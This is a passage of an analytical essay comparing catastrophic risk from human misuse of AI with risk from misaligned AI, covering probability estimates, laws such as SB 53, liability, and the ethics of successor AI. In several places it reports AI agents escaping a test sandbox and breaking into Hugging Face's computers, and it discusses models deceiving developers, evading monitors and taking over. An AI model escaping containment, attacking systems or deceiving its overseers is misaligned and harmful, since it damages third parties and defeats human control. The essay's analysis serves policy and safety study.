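He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would probably each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He also imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could, with a year's work, make a disease that kills billions. He thinks civilisation there would probably last only a few years.

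An example with invented numbers shows how the danger grows with access. Suppose that a million people have the means to attempt extinction, and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them tries in a given year is

1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

If a million people had the means, the chance of at least one attempt over ten years would be about 63 percent. If only ten thousand had the means, the yearly chance would be about 0.1 percent, which is why restricting access is so useful against misuse. But most attempts would presumably fail. If one in a hundred succeeded, the yearly risk of extinction with a million people would be only about 0.1 percent.

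The risk from copies of one AI model doesn't add up in this way, because the copies share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Suppose there is a 9.5 percent chance that training has given a model a hidden aim that would lead it to attack people. If the developer runs a million copies, the chance that any of them has the aim is still 9.5 percent, because either all of them have it or none do.

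The chance of an attack is then the same as with the million people, but the attack could be much larger because a million copies might act together. The chance of two or more people trying in the same year is only about 0.5 percent. Halving the number of people with access would roughly halve the risk from them, but running half as many copies wouldn't make the model less likely to be flawed. But a developer who finds the flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, while a psychiatrist who examines one dangerous person learns very little about the other 999,999 people.

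The example simplifies how both people and AI agents behave. Bostrom notes that one attack would give others the idea, so people don't act fully independently. AI agents don't all behave alike. For example, at least one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

Bostrom's argument also covers outcomes short of extinction. He counts civilisation as devastated if 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if the global economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. In the worst version of his scenario where bombs are easy to make, attacks by many separate people might end while some people are still alive, because society would be too damaged for anyone to build more bombs. A disease that spreads by itself would not be limited in this way, since it can keep spreading without anyone making more of it.

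### How capable the AI would have to be

RAND's list of requirements suggests an argument that misuse could cause extinction only with the help of an AI that would be dangerous anyway:

1. To kill everyone directly, an attacker must control dangerous physical systems, hide the plan, and reach survivors after society has collapsed.
2. People could do this only with an AI that can plan and act by itself for a long time, perhaps after its operators are dead.
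3. An AI that capable could also cause extinction in pursuit of its own aims, if it had aims that conflicted with human survival.
4. So whenever misuse could kill everyone, the AI's own aims matter too.

The Existential Risk Observatory similarly thinks AI will pose an existential risk once it is capable enough for humanity to lose control, whether because of misalignment or bad actors. The table shows how RAND's requirements would apply to each.

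| Requirement | If a person wants extinction | If a misaligned AI causes it |
|---|---|---|
| An aim | The person supplies it | Training produces it, or deaths follow from some other aim |
| Control of physical systems | The person may have some already, and the AI gets the rest | The AI has to get all of it |
| Help and secrecy | The person can recruit helpers and give the AI cover | The AI has to deceive or pay people |
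| Carrying on after the collapse | The AI has to continue without its operator | The AI has to maintain itself |

The person makes the early steps easier but contributes almost nothing to the last one, which is the best evidence for the second step of the argument.

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider biological weapons the only existing kind with which terrorists could plausibly threaten humanity on their own, because a contagious disease multiplies and spreads without further help. The attacker wouldn't need an AI to keep the attack going, and a narrow scientific tool with no aims of its own might be enough to help design the pathogen. Some experts think the technical obstacles are still formidable, while others expect biotechnology to bring such threats almost inevitably. Kallenborn and Ackerman suspect that terrorists might become capable of such an attack in the not-too-distant future.

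The argument therefore fails for a pandemic that kills billions, which somebody might cause with an AI far too weak to threaten humanity by itself. The argument is stronger for extinction. People who avoid all contact with the infected can escape a disease, and RAND's team thought that an attacker would need some other way to kill them. According to the Observatory, the full RAND report concludes that the biological route would require generally capable robots to be common. The Observatory thinks an AI could hire or persuade people instead. Either way, the attacker would need much more than a design tool.

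The survivors might still die out on their own, from hunger or because too few of them found each other. That would be indirect extinction, which does not require a capable AI. If Vermeer is right that a few thousand people could revive the species, this outcome is less likely, but nobody has tested that claim after a worldwide collapse.

Terrorists might also contribute to an extinction they couldn't cause alone. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe someone sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid, or removing the safeguards from a superintelligence. A frightened government might also rush a superintelligence into service to hunt down terrorists. In the superintelligence cases, misuse starts the chain of events, but a misaligned AI does the killing. The attackers need only modest abilities, but whether everyone dies depends on the AI's aims.

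### Outcomes as bad as extinction

Misuse might deserve as much attention as misalignment even if it is less likely to kill everyone, because it could lead to something equally bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation focused on the risk of extreme suffering, published Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* in November 2024. Martin looked for ways that human decisions about AI could lead to outcomes "at least as bad as human extinction".

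Martin's "misuse" includes reckless deployment as well as intentional harm, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) explains, so it covers much of what other researchers call structural risk. Martin rated how plausible each kind of scenario was and how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe if it happened. Martin says the ratings are based on intuition, not rigorous evidence.

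| Kind of scenario | Plausibility | Severity | Does anyone intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High | Usually, though a war could start through a miscalculation |
| Lasting totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high | Usually |
| Decay of society | High | Moderate to low | Mostly not |

Martin considers war the biggest threat, because new technologies have often been destructive in wars and it is fairly clear how AI could make one worse. In one scenario, the United States and China compete over Taiwan and the development of AGI. Both build new weapons, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan sets off a "60-Second War" that might do more damage than a nuclear war. Many people in such a war would intend to kill, but probably none would want extinction.

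Under lasting totalitarianism, one group uses its lead in AI to impose its values on everyone else, with no possibility of resistance or change. Martin thinks this is unlikely because totalitarian states are rare. Their rarity is weaker evidence if AI can replace soldiers and officials, as it does in Forethought's coup scenarios.

The regime could also grow out of a reasonable precaution if governments introduced mass surveillance to stop individuals from building terrible weapons, then kept it for other purposes. Bostrom thinks a world in which individuals could easily kill hundreds of millions would need real-time surveillance everywhere. So surveillance meant to keep the apocalyptic residual from killing everyone might make permanent tyranny more likely. The people living under it would at least be alive, and many of them might reject the moral judgement that their situation is as bad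 as extinction.

### What the probability estimates measure

No current survey seems to include experts' separate estimates of the chance of extinction from misuse and from misalignment. The closest survey is several years old and covers existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked people who worked on AI safety and governance what they thought would have gone wrong if AI had caused such a catastrophe. Martin, who dates the survey to 2019, reports that the median answers gave about 40 percent of the probability to war, misuse and "other" combined, with about half of that going to "other". Most of the remaining 60 percent or so went to kinds of AI takeover.

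Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the same people put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent. A crude estimate from multiplying medians would be about 2 percent for war and misuse together and about 6 percent for AI takeover. Individual estimates of the overall chance ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent, and the respondents' median confidence in how they divided it was only 2 out of 7.

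More recent surveys cover smaller disasters. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) described a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But an event could count as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 percent chance, but that category includes weapons development and cyberattacks as well as misalignment, so the estimate doesn't separate human misuse from misaligned AI.

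MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that the experts expected cost-effective precautions to make the harms less severe. Even with these precautions, they thought dangerous capabilities had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and thought the same of weapons and cyberattacks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found in May and June 2026 that experts and people with a strong forecasting record thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harm by 2050. That forecast is about large-scale harm, not extinction.

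Christiano's recent estimates concern only misaligned AI. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that even an American president would be as powerless against them as an ordinary person is against the US military. He thinks the chance of a takeover is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

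A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. A steady 10 percent a year would come to about 27 percent over three years. This is compatible with the earlier coin-flip estimate, because that estimate assumes a race and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

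Christiano also thinks theft by humans could make misalignment more dangerous. If a company slowed down because its AI seemed unsafe, a rival country could steal the AI and race ahead with it. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

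These are not estimates of extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if they couldn't keep their environment habitable. But he says a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived. Wells's subtitle, that AI will probably kill most of us, goes further than the remarks Wells quotes. Christiano did tell his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

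Estimates from other well-known people vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists probabilities of doom ranging from Elon Musk's estimate of about 20 percent to safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10 to 20 percent but says that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

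The numbers are guesses, but there are other reasons to doubt that misaligned AI could kill everyone. AI's most impressive recent results are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, whereas a takeover would have to work in an unpredictable physical world against armed opponents. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to manage without the people who maintain its machines, and would need some reason to kill the survivors or take what they live on.

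Christiano disagrees about the first part. He thinks even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. The incidents of 2026 don't settle this, because the agents broke into computers that people were still powering, cooling and repairing.

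## Whether laws and liability should treat the two differently

Governments have to make rules for AI before anyone knows whether misuse or misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe. They could write separate rules for each, or one set for dangerous AI in general. Which is better depends largely on when a law can still make a difference, because a malicious person and a misaligned model become dangerous at different points.

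### The case for separate rules

Misuse involves a person, and governments have plenty of experience with dangerous people. They can punish criminals, keep them away from the tools they need, and protect whatever they might attack. For example, a law could require AI companies to check who their customers are and DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, so that a terrorist would have to get past both.

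An AI can develop a harmful aim during training, before it has any customers. If the company then uses the AI only for its own research, there are no customers to screen, and a law about released products doesn't apply. At least one of the OpenAI models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face had not been released. Rules against misalignment therefore have to cover how companies train AI and how they use it internally.

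Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Whether somebody misuses an AI depends on how many people can use it, what they want, what other resources they have and who is watching them. Governments can affect all of these, even after a model's release. But if an AI is powerful enough to overcome every human institution and wants to, no law will restrain it once it is loose. The law has to work earlier or not at all. (Gradual disempowerment would leave more time.)

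This is a strong argument for regulating training and internal use, but a weaker one for having separate rules for misuse and misalignment. In Forethought's coup scenario, the company head who makes AI systems secretly loyal to himself also does it in training, without any customers involved. An inspector looking for hidden aims that arose by accident might also find the loyalty he trained in deliberately.

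### Terrorists, states and open models

Ngo thinks the size of the group behind a danger should matter more to lawmakers than whether the danger is misuse or misalignment. In his bioweapons example, lawmakers who fear terrorists have a reason to ban open-weight models, while those who fear hostile states may have a reason to allow them. Both dangers are misuse, so knowing that a danger is misuse isn't enough to decide on a ban.

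Ngo also pairs rogue AI with the concentration of power. A law that stopped any one model from running most of an army would help against both a misaligned model and a president to whom the model was loyal.

Legislators need to know the source of a threat as well as its size. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, publishing a model's weights makes it harder to ensure that people run it in an aligned form, and gives more people a chance to misuse it. It also lets independent researchers study the model's safety and keeps powerful AI from belonging to only a few. A legislator who fears misalignment has to weigh the risk that people will run copies carelessly against the benefit of extra safety research, while one who fears misuse has to consider what terrorists or states might do with the model.

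Boaz Barak describes a conflict between control (restricting access to the best AI) and distribution (spreading it), which applies to a wider range of dangers. The table shows whether some common fears are reasons for control or for distribution.

| Main fear | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists with a pathogen | Control, at least for a while | Refusals and restrictions buy time to build other defences |
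| Criminal hackers | Distribution, in Barak's view | Defenders can find and repair flaws |
| Hostile states | Distribution, in Ngo's view | The states will have AI anyway |
| A power grab at home | Distribution | The press, courts and citizens need strong AI too |
| A misaligned superintelligence | Mostly control | Fewer developers are easier to supervise |

The first two rows could describe the same terrorists at different times. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes software cheap to repair and could give even a small business a security team that works around the clock. Attackers may still have an early advantage if they adopt AI faster. He is less sure about biology. Because open models keep improving, he doubts that companies can withhold dangerous biological advice forever, and he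 wants governments to use the time before then to improve disease detection, vaccines and DNA screening.

Barak would accept some restrictions if they were narrow and addressed "specific measurable risks". That standard suits pathogens better than hidden aims, because a tester can measure how much a model knows about viruses, but a model that is deceiving its developers may score perfectly on every test of its intentions. Barak expects warning signs before a model can deceive its developers that well. If he is wrong, a rule that depends on measurements will come too late for misalignment in particular.

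The same conflict arises over privacy. Some AI services keep no record of what their customers ask, which protects people from government surveillance but also hides anyone using the service to design a weapon. Barak suggests letting AI monitors, but not humans, read the records, with strict rules about what the monitors may report. Like his plan for overseeing governments, this works only if the monitors are aligned.

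### Resilience, whatever the source

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to sit outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can work without that information. They would also work if a misaligned AI sent the email, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same defences against misalignment.

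They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people have powerful AI. A country that relies on nonproliferation has little else to protect it if a model leaks or training becomes cheap. Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To lengthen that gap, a government would need increasingly harsh measures, such as licences for publishing models or limits on where researchers may travel.

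They also compare AI with encryption. The US government once feared that criminals would use encryption software to hide their messages, so it restricted exports of the software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later governments removed most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their approach has a drawback if they are wrong about superintelligence. Spreading open models would make society less dependent on a few companies, but could release something nobody can control. They distinguish measures that help in any future, such as early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, from measures that help only if AI stays manageable. They would pursue the second kind cautiously and be ready to change course.

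Their treatment of misalignment is less convincing. They argue that an AI without common sense would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been trusted with anything important. They did the damage during testing, which was supposed to reveal the problem safely.

Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to restricting AI companies also applies mostly to misuse. They think a government needs an especially good reason to restrict people who aren't directly responsible for a harm. A terrorist who misuses a model is directly responsible, and the company only built the tool. But if a model attacks someone on its own, the company that trained it is the closest thing to a responsible party. So a restriction on developers may be fair as a precaution against misalignment even if it seems unfair as a precaution against terrorists.

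### Measures that lower both risks

Legislators who can't decide whether misuse or misalignment is the worse danger could start with measures that help against both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements". The table lists their main examples, along with the incident reporting that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

| Measure | Why it helps against misuse | Why it helps against misalignment |
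|---|---|---|
| Slowing the race | Companies have less reason to skimp on safeguards | Companies have more time to look for bad aims |
| Outside assessment before release | Assessors can try to get round the safeguards | Assessors can test how the model behaves by itself |
| Compulsory safety cases | The company must argue that users can't easily cause disaster | The company must argue that the model won't, or can't |
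| Clear liability | Weak safeguards become expensive | Careless training and testing become expensive |
| Customer checks | Criminals find it harder to get access | Little direct help, though they may stop human accomplices |
| Incident reporting | Other companies learn how criminals work | Other companies learn how models fail |

Customer checks do little against misalignment, but they belong on the list because they don't make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find no clear reason why a social measure that works well against one danger would increase the other. They contrast this with public funding for alignment research, which could pay for methods that help people misuse AI. They see this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to favour governance over narrow technical fixes.

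Whether a measure is uniform depends on its details. If only the more careful countries slow down, they may mainly let a less careful one catch up. Outside assessors need deep access to a model, which gives spies more people to bribe.

### What the laws cover

Existing rules mostly put misuse and misalignment under the same heading. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

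- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Helping to make a weapon is usually misuse, and evading control is usually misalignment. The item about unsupervised crimes covers both, since it applies to an agent that a thief sends to steal and to an agent that steals for reasons of its own. This makes it a very good example for Ngo of a law that applies regardless of who is in charge.

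New York's legislature gave more weight to whether a human or an AI caused the harm when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. If another human inflicted the harm, the bill required it to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this standard was narrower than California's. The bill did not require this when an AI committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice.

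The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Here is how the three compare:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's 2025 bill | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No fixed number |
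| Typical misuse | Expert help with weapons | Weapons | Weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Typical misalignment | Evading control, or crimes without human oversight | Crimes without human intervention | Loss of control |
| Does the source change the rules? | Mainly through duties about internal use | Yes, with a stricter test when a human inflicts the harm | The same process of assessment applies to each risk |

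SB 53's duties differ between misuse and misalignment mainly when a company uses its own models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. These rules cover misalignment before a model is released, as the argument for separate rules requires, but they let the company choose its precautions. Companies' published plans also tend to be much vaguer about loss of control than about weapons, and often describe open research questions instead of safeguards.

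The rules on reporting incidents are weaker still. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A thief could therefore copy a leading model and spend a year planning an attack before the rule required anyone to report the theft. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the bill's supporters weakened earlier drafts to satisfy opponents. They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

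The law does have one rule for misaligned models that doesn't depend on injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the rule excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI didn't have to tell the state about the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had died and the agents were in a safety evaluation. But OpenAI had designed that evaluation to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a lawyer might dispute whether the exclusion applies. A clearer rule would cover any model that gets out of a test and into somebody else's computers.

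Given Ngo's point about size, a bigger gap is that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act cover companies in more detail than the organisations with the most weapons. SB 53 doesn't count lawful activity by the federal government as a catastrophic risk, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. There are constitutional reasons for this, since California can't supervise the US Army. Forethought's proposals for limiting any one person's control over military AI would need separate laws.

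### Who pays when nobody meant any harm

Liability means having to pay for harm one has caused. It treats misuse and misalignment differently even where the safety rules don't, because a deliberate crime can break the chain of responsibility between a company and a victim. The details vary from place to place, but a typical negligence case over misuse would go like this:

1. A company releases a model with careless safeguards.
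2. A criminal gets round them and uses the model's help to poison a town's water.
3. The victims sue the company. They have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries.
4. The company replies that the criminal caused them by freely choosing to poison people. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause. If the court agrees, responsibility stops with the criminal.
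5. The victims answer that the crime was foreseeable, and that preventing such crimes was the whole purpose of the safeguards. A landlord who never repairs the lock on the front door can be liable for a burglary on similar grounds.

Now suppose the company's own agent poisons the water while pursuing an aim nobody gave it. The company can't use the defence in step 4, because there is no criminal to blame and the law doesn't treat an AI as a person who makes free choices and can answer for them.

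The victims might still lose. The company could argue that it took every reasonable precaution, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, or that the operator had carelessly switched off a safeguard. But each published incident makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behavior. After the summer of 2026, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that nobody had thought agents might break out of a test.

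Two lawsuits against OpenAI illustrate the difference. One is Florida's, which includes claims for negligence, strict liability (which doesn't require proof of carelessness) and public nuisance. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. For that part of the case, OpenAI can point to a person who allegedly decided to kill people, and Florida has to persuade a court that the company is responsible anyway.

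California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, largely over the Hugging Face attack. The state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). OpenAI says it has improved its safety since the summer.

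Bonta also said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." That is a reasonable legal position whether or not the agents were misaligned, because OpenAI trained them, ran the test and built the enclosure they escaped from, with no customer or other operator involved. Responsibility will be harder to assign in most future cases. If a hospital buys an agent from one company, which built it on another company's model, all three may blame each other for what it does.

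Criminal law, by contrast, is easier to apply to misuse, because prosecutors have an obvious defendant. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same attack, it would probably be a crime under the federal computer fraud law and lead to an indictment or sanctions. That law depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. The victims do, however, have a simpler civil case against the developer when the cause is misalignment rather than misuse.

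It makes sense to keep some of this difference. A company that took good care but was outwitted by a brilliant criminal has done less wrong than one whose own agent attacked people. But if courts always treated the crime as breaking the chain of causation, developers would have too little reason to build good safeguards. The 2023 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues avoids this problem by making developers liable in both situations. New York's original test was a compromise between these approaches. It held a developer responsible for another person's crime only if the crime was a probable result of what the developer had done.

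### Why liability can't deter extinction

Liability changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects to be around to pay, and a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so removing the risk would be worth spending up to that much. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't spend more than that on prevention.

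Extinction is the extreme case, since no court would be left to award damages. The company's owners would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing to that reason.

Lawsuits over smaller incidents could still help if the same carelessness would eventually cause a larger one. California's case might make every AI company improve its test environments. Such lawsuits are likely to work better against misuse than against the worst kind of misalignment. Criminals rarely start with their most ambitious crime, so weak safeguards will usually produce some smaller cases to sue over. But a deceptive AI that waits until it can win might give nobody grounds to sue before it is too late.

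Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because liability has other limits, including the difficulty of proving what caused a harm and the risk of discouraging useful inventions. They are also sceptical of rules that restrict AI in advance, because nobody can reliably estimate the dangers of a new technology before people use it. Their scepticism is sensible for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but rules to prevent extinction can only work in advance.

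### Permission before the harm

Dario Amodei has moved towards rules of this kind. In an earlier essay, he compared AI models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development.

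Amodei would deal with both dangers in one law because both depend on what developers do. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well the company tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the company trained it, how well anyone can see what it is doing, and whether the company will hold it back if something looks wrong.

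Most of the plan would work whether the danger came from humans or AI systems. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice weak safeguards, a model with strange aims or a chief executive with secret plans. But the speed limit is mainly a defence against misalignment. Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one, so that people can examine it before it passes any flaws on to its successors.

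Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That seems very short, because Anthropic took about two months to decide that Claude's break-ins during tests were misalignment and not honest mistakes, even though it already knew which behaviour to investigate.

The plan may not become law soon. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Congress could become more receptive when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Stanton (2026) warns in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may not.

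A government regulator that can block any company's model can also influence who gets the best AI, which would be very useful to a president planning to seize power. MIRI's proposal that nobody build superintelligence might require even more control, since someone would have to check that every country was complying. Barak thinks a verified pause should be among the options, but he warns that very intrusive inspections could themselves concentrate power. Spreading this authority could partly reduce the risk, for example by letting courts review the regulator's decisions and giving legislators their own evaluators. That would make the regulator slower, which matters most if a model is already copying itself.

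## Whether the two catastrophes would be equally bad

If a pathogen kills everyone, each person loses the rest of their life and everyone they love. That loss is just as great whether a terrorist or an AI released the pathogen, so people who say the source doesn't matter are right about this. But two extinctions with the same death toll could still differ in how much people suffer first, whether anything of value survives, and how much wrong somebody has done.

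How much people suffer depends mostly on how they are killed. A disease that kills within days is equally painful whoever releases it. It matters more who does the killing if it takes years, because a person who hates his victims may want them to suffer, while an AI that wants their land or electricity gains nothing from their pain. But such an AI has no reason to spare them pain either. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about a world that gives up farming, many of the last people starve, though nobody set out to be cruel.

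### What would be left afterwards

If people killed everyone with a pathogen, other species and empty cities would remain. Another intelligent species might eventually evolve, but nothing would continue from where humanity stopped. An AI that killed everyone might keep thinking and building, and perhaps spread to other stars. If that future had some value, the AI catastrophe would be less bad overall, though just as bad for its victims.

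RAND's team concluded that killing the last survivors would take a system able to keep running without people. If a terrorist succeeded, an AI would therefore probably outlast humanity, as it would after a catastrophe caused by misalignment, and nobody would be left to give it new orders. How bad the outcome is depends on what the surviving AI is like, and knowing who started the killing tells us only a little about that.

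In a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano asked which AI systems would be good successors, meaning that it would be reasonable to hand them the world. In one deliberately implausible example, developers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its people the real world and put them in charge. Nobody designed these people to serve us, yet their future might be about as worthwhile as our own. Christiano calls an AI aligned only if it is trying to do what its operator wants, so our approval of these people's values would not make them aligned, though one reader argued that it would.

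He didn't think we should welcome whatever successors we produce. People who would welcome them are comparing AI to children, and he thought corporations were just as good a comparison. Our successor might be like an automated PepsiCo that pursues its own version of profit across the universe.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes nearly the opposite criticism, that people picture a misaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser and so assume its future would be almost worthless. According to the essay, it is unclear whether a misaligned AI would be less likely than an aligned one to be conscious or to create conscious minds. If that is unclear, someone who wants as much welfare as possible, in any kind of mind, can't be sure that alignment makes the future better.

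That uncertainty includes some very bad possibilities, so the survival of something after us is not in itself a consolation. An AI with no experiences could spread through the galaxy and leave no room for other life that might have arisen there, which would be worse than an empty Earth. An AI that found pain an efficient way to control its worker programs might fill the same space with suffering.

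Some people hope that AI will replace humanity, a view known as successionism. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor". When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, the organiser told him that most people in the room disagreed. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton considers succession to AI inevitable and thinks we shouldn't resist it. But inevitability is a poor reason to approve of something, since we object to murder even though everyone eventually dies.

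*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the view. People who build AI while believing that it might end humanity feel a tension, and they can relieve it by deciding that humanity's end would be good. That may be true of some successionists, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. *Why I am not a successionist* addresses the disagreement more directly. It contrasts an ordinary outlook, on which a good world is one where your friends and family flourish, with an impartial one, on which it doesn't matter what a mind is made of. Someone with the ordinary outlook can admit that an AI civilisation would be magnificent and still not want to die for it.

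Someone can strongly support giving AI power without welcoming a misaligned successor. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could become wiser and more virtuous than people. Under this proposal, there should first be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, and they should already have done well at smaller jobs, such as running a company. An AI that killed everyone against its developer's wishes would not meet the first condition.

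Bentham's Bulldog also explains why the value of any successor is hard to judge. On one theory of population ethics, the value of a population is its total welfare. On another, adding a happy life improves the world only if that life's welfare exceeds some critical level. Suppose an AI creates trillions of digital minds whose lives are barely worth living. This could be the best thing that ever happened on the first theory, but worse than not creating them on the second.

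In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) believe that humanity has intrinsic value and that we should protect it from extinction, but that an artificial successor might preserve some of that value if a virus or climate change were about to kill us all. If so, the source of the catastrophe matters, because people dying of a terrorist's plague might have time to build such a successor, whereas a rogue superintelligence would have a reason to stop them, since it could use the computers itself.

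If only harm to existing people counts, a civilisation that arises after our deaths cannot make our extinction less bad, however brilliant it is, because it does nothing for us. About eight billion people die in either case, so the two extinctions are equally bad apart from any difference in suffering.

### Who would make the worse ruler

Takeover is different, because people may survive it and have to live with whoever wins. Tom Davidson, who led the research on AI-enabled coups, compared human and AI rulers in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He leaned towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

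Davidson first compares an average person with an average AI. Evolution favoured selfishness that people could get away with, and ordinary life often still rewards it. Developers reward AI for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can watch its behaviour far more closely than anyone watches a child's. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

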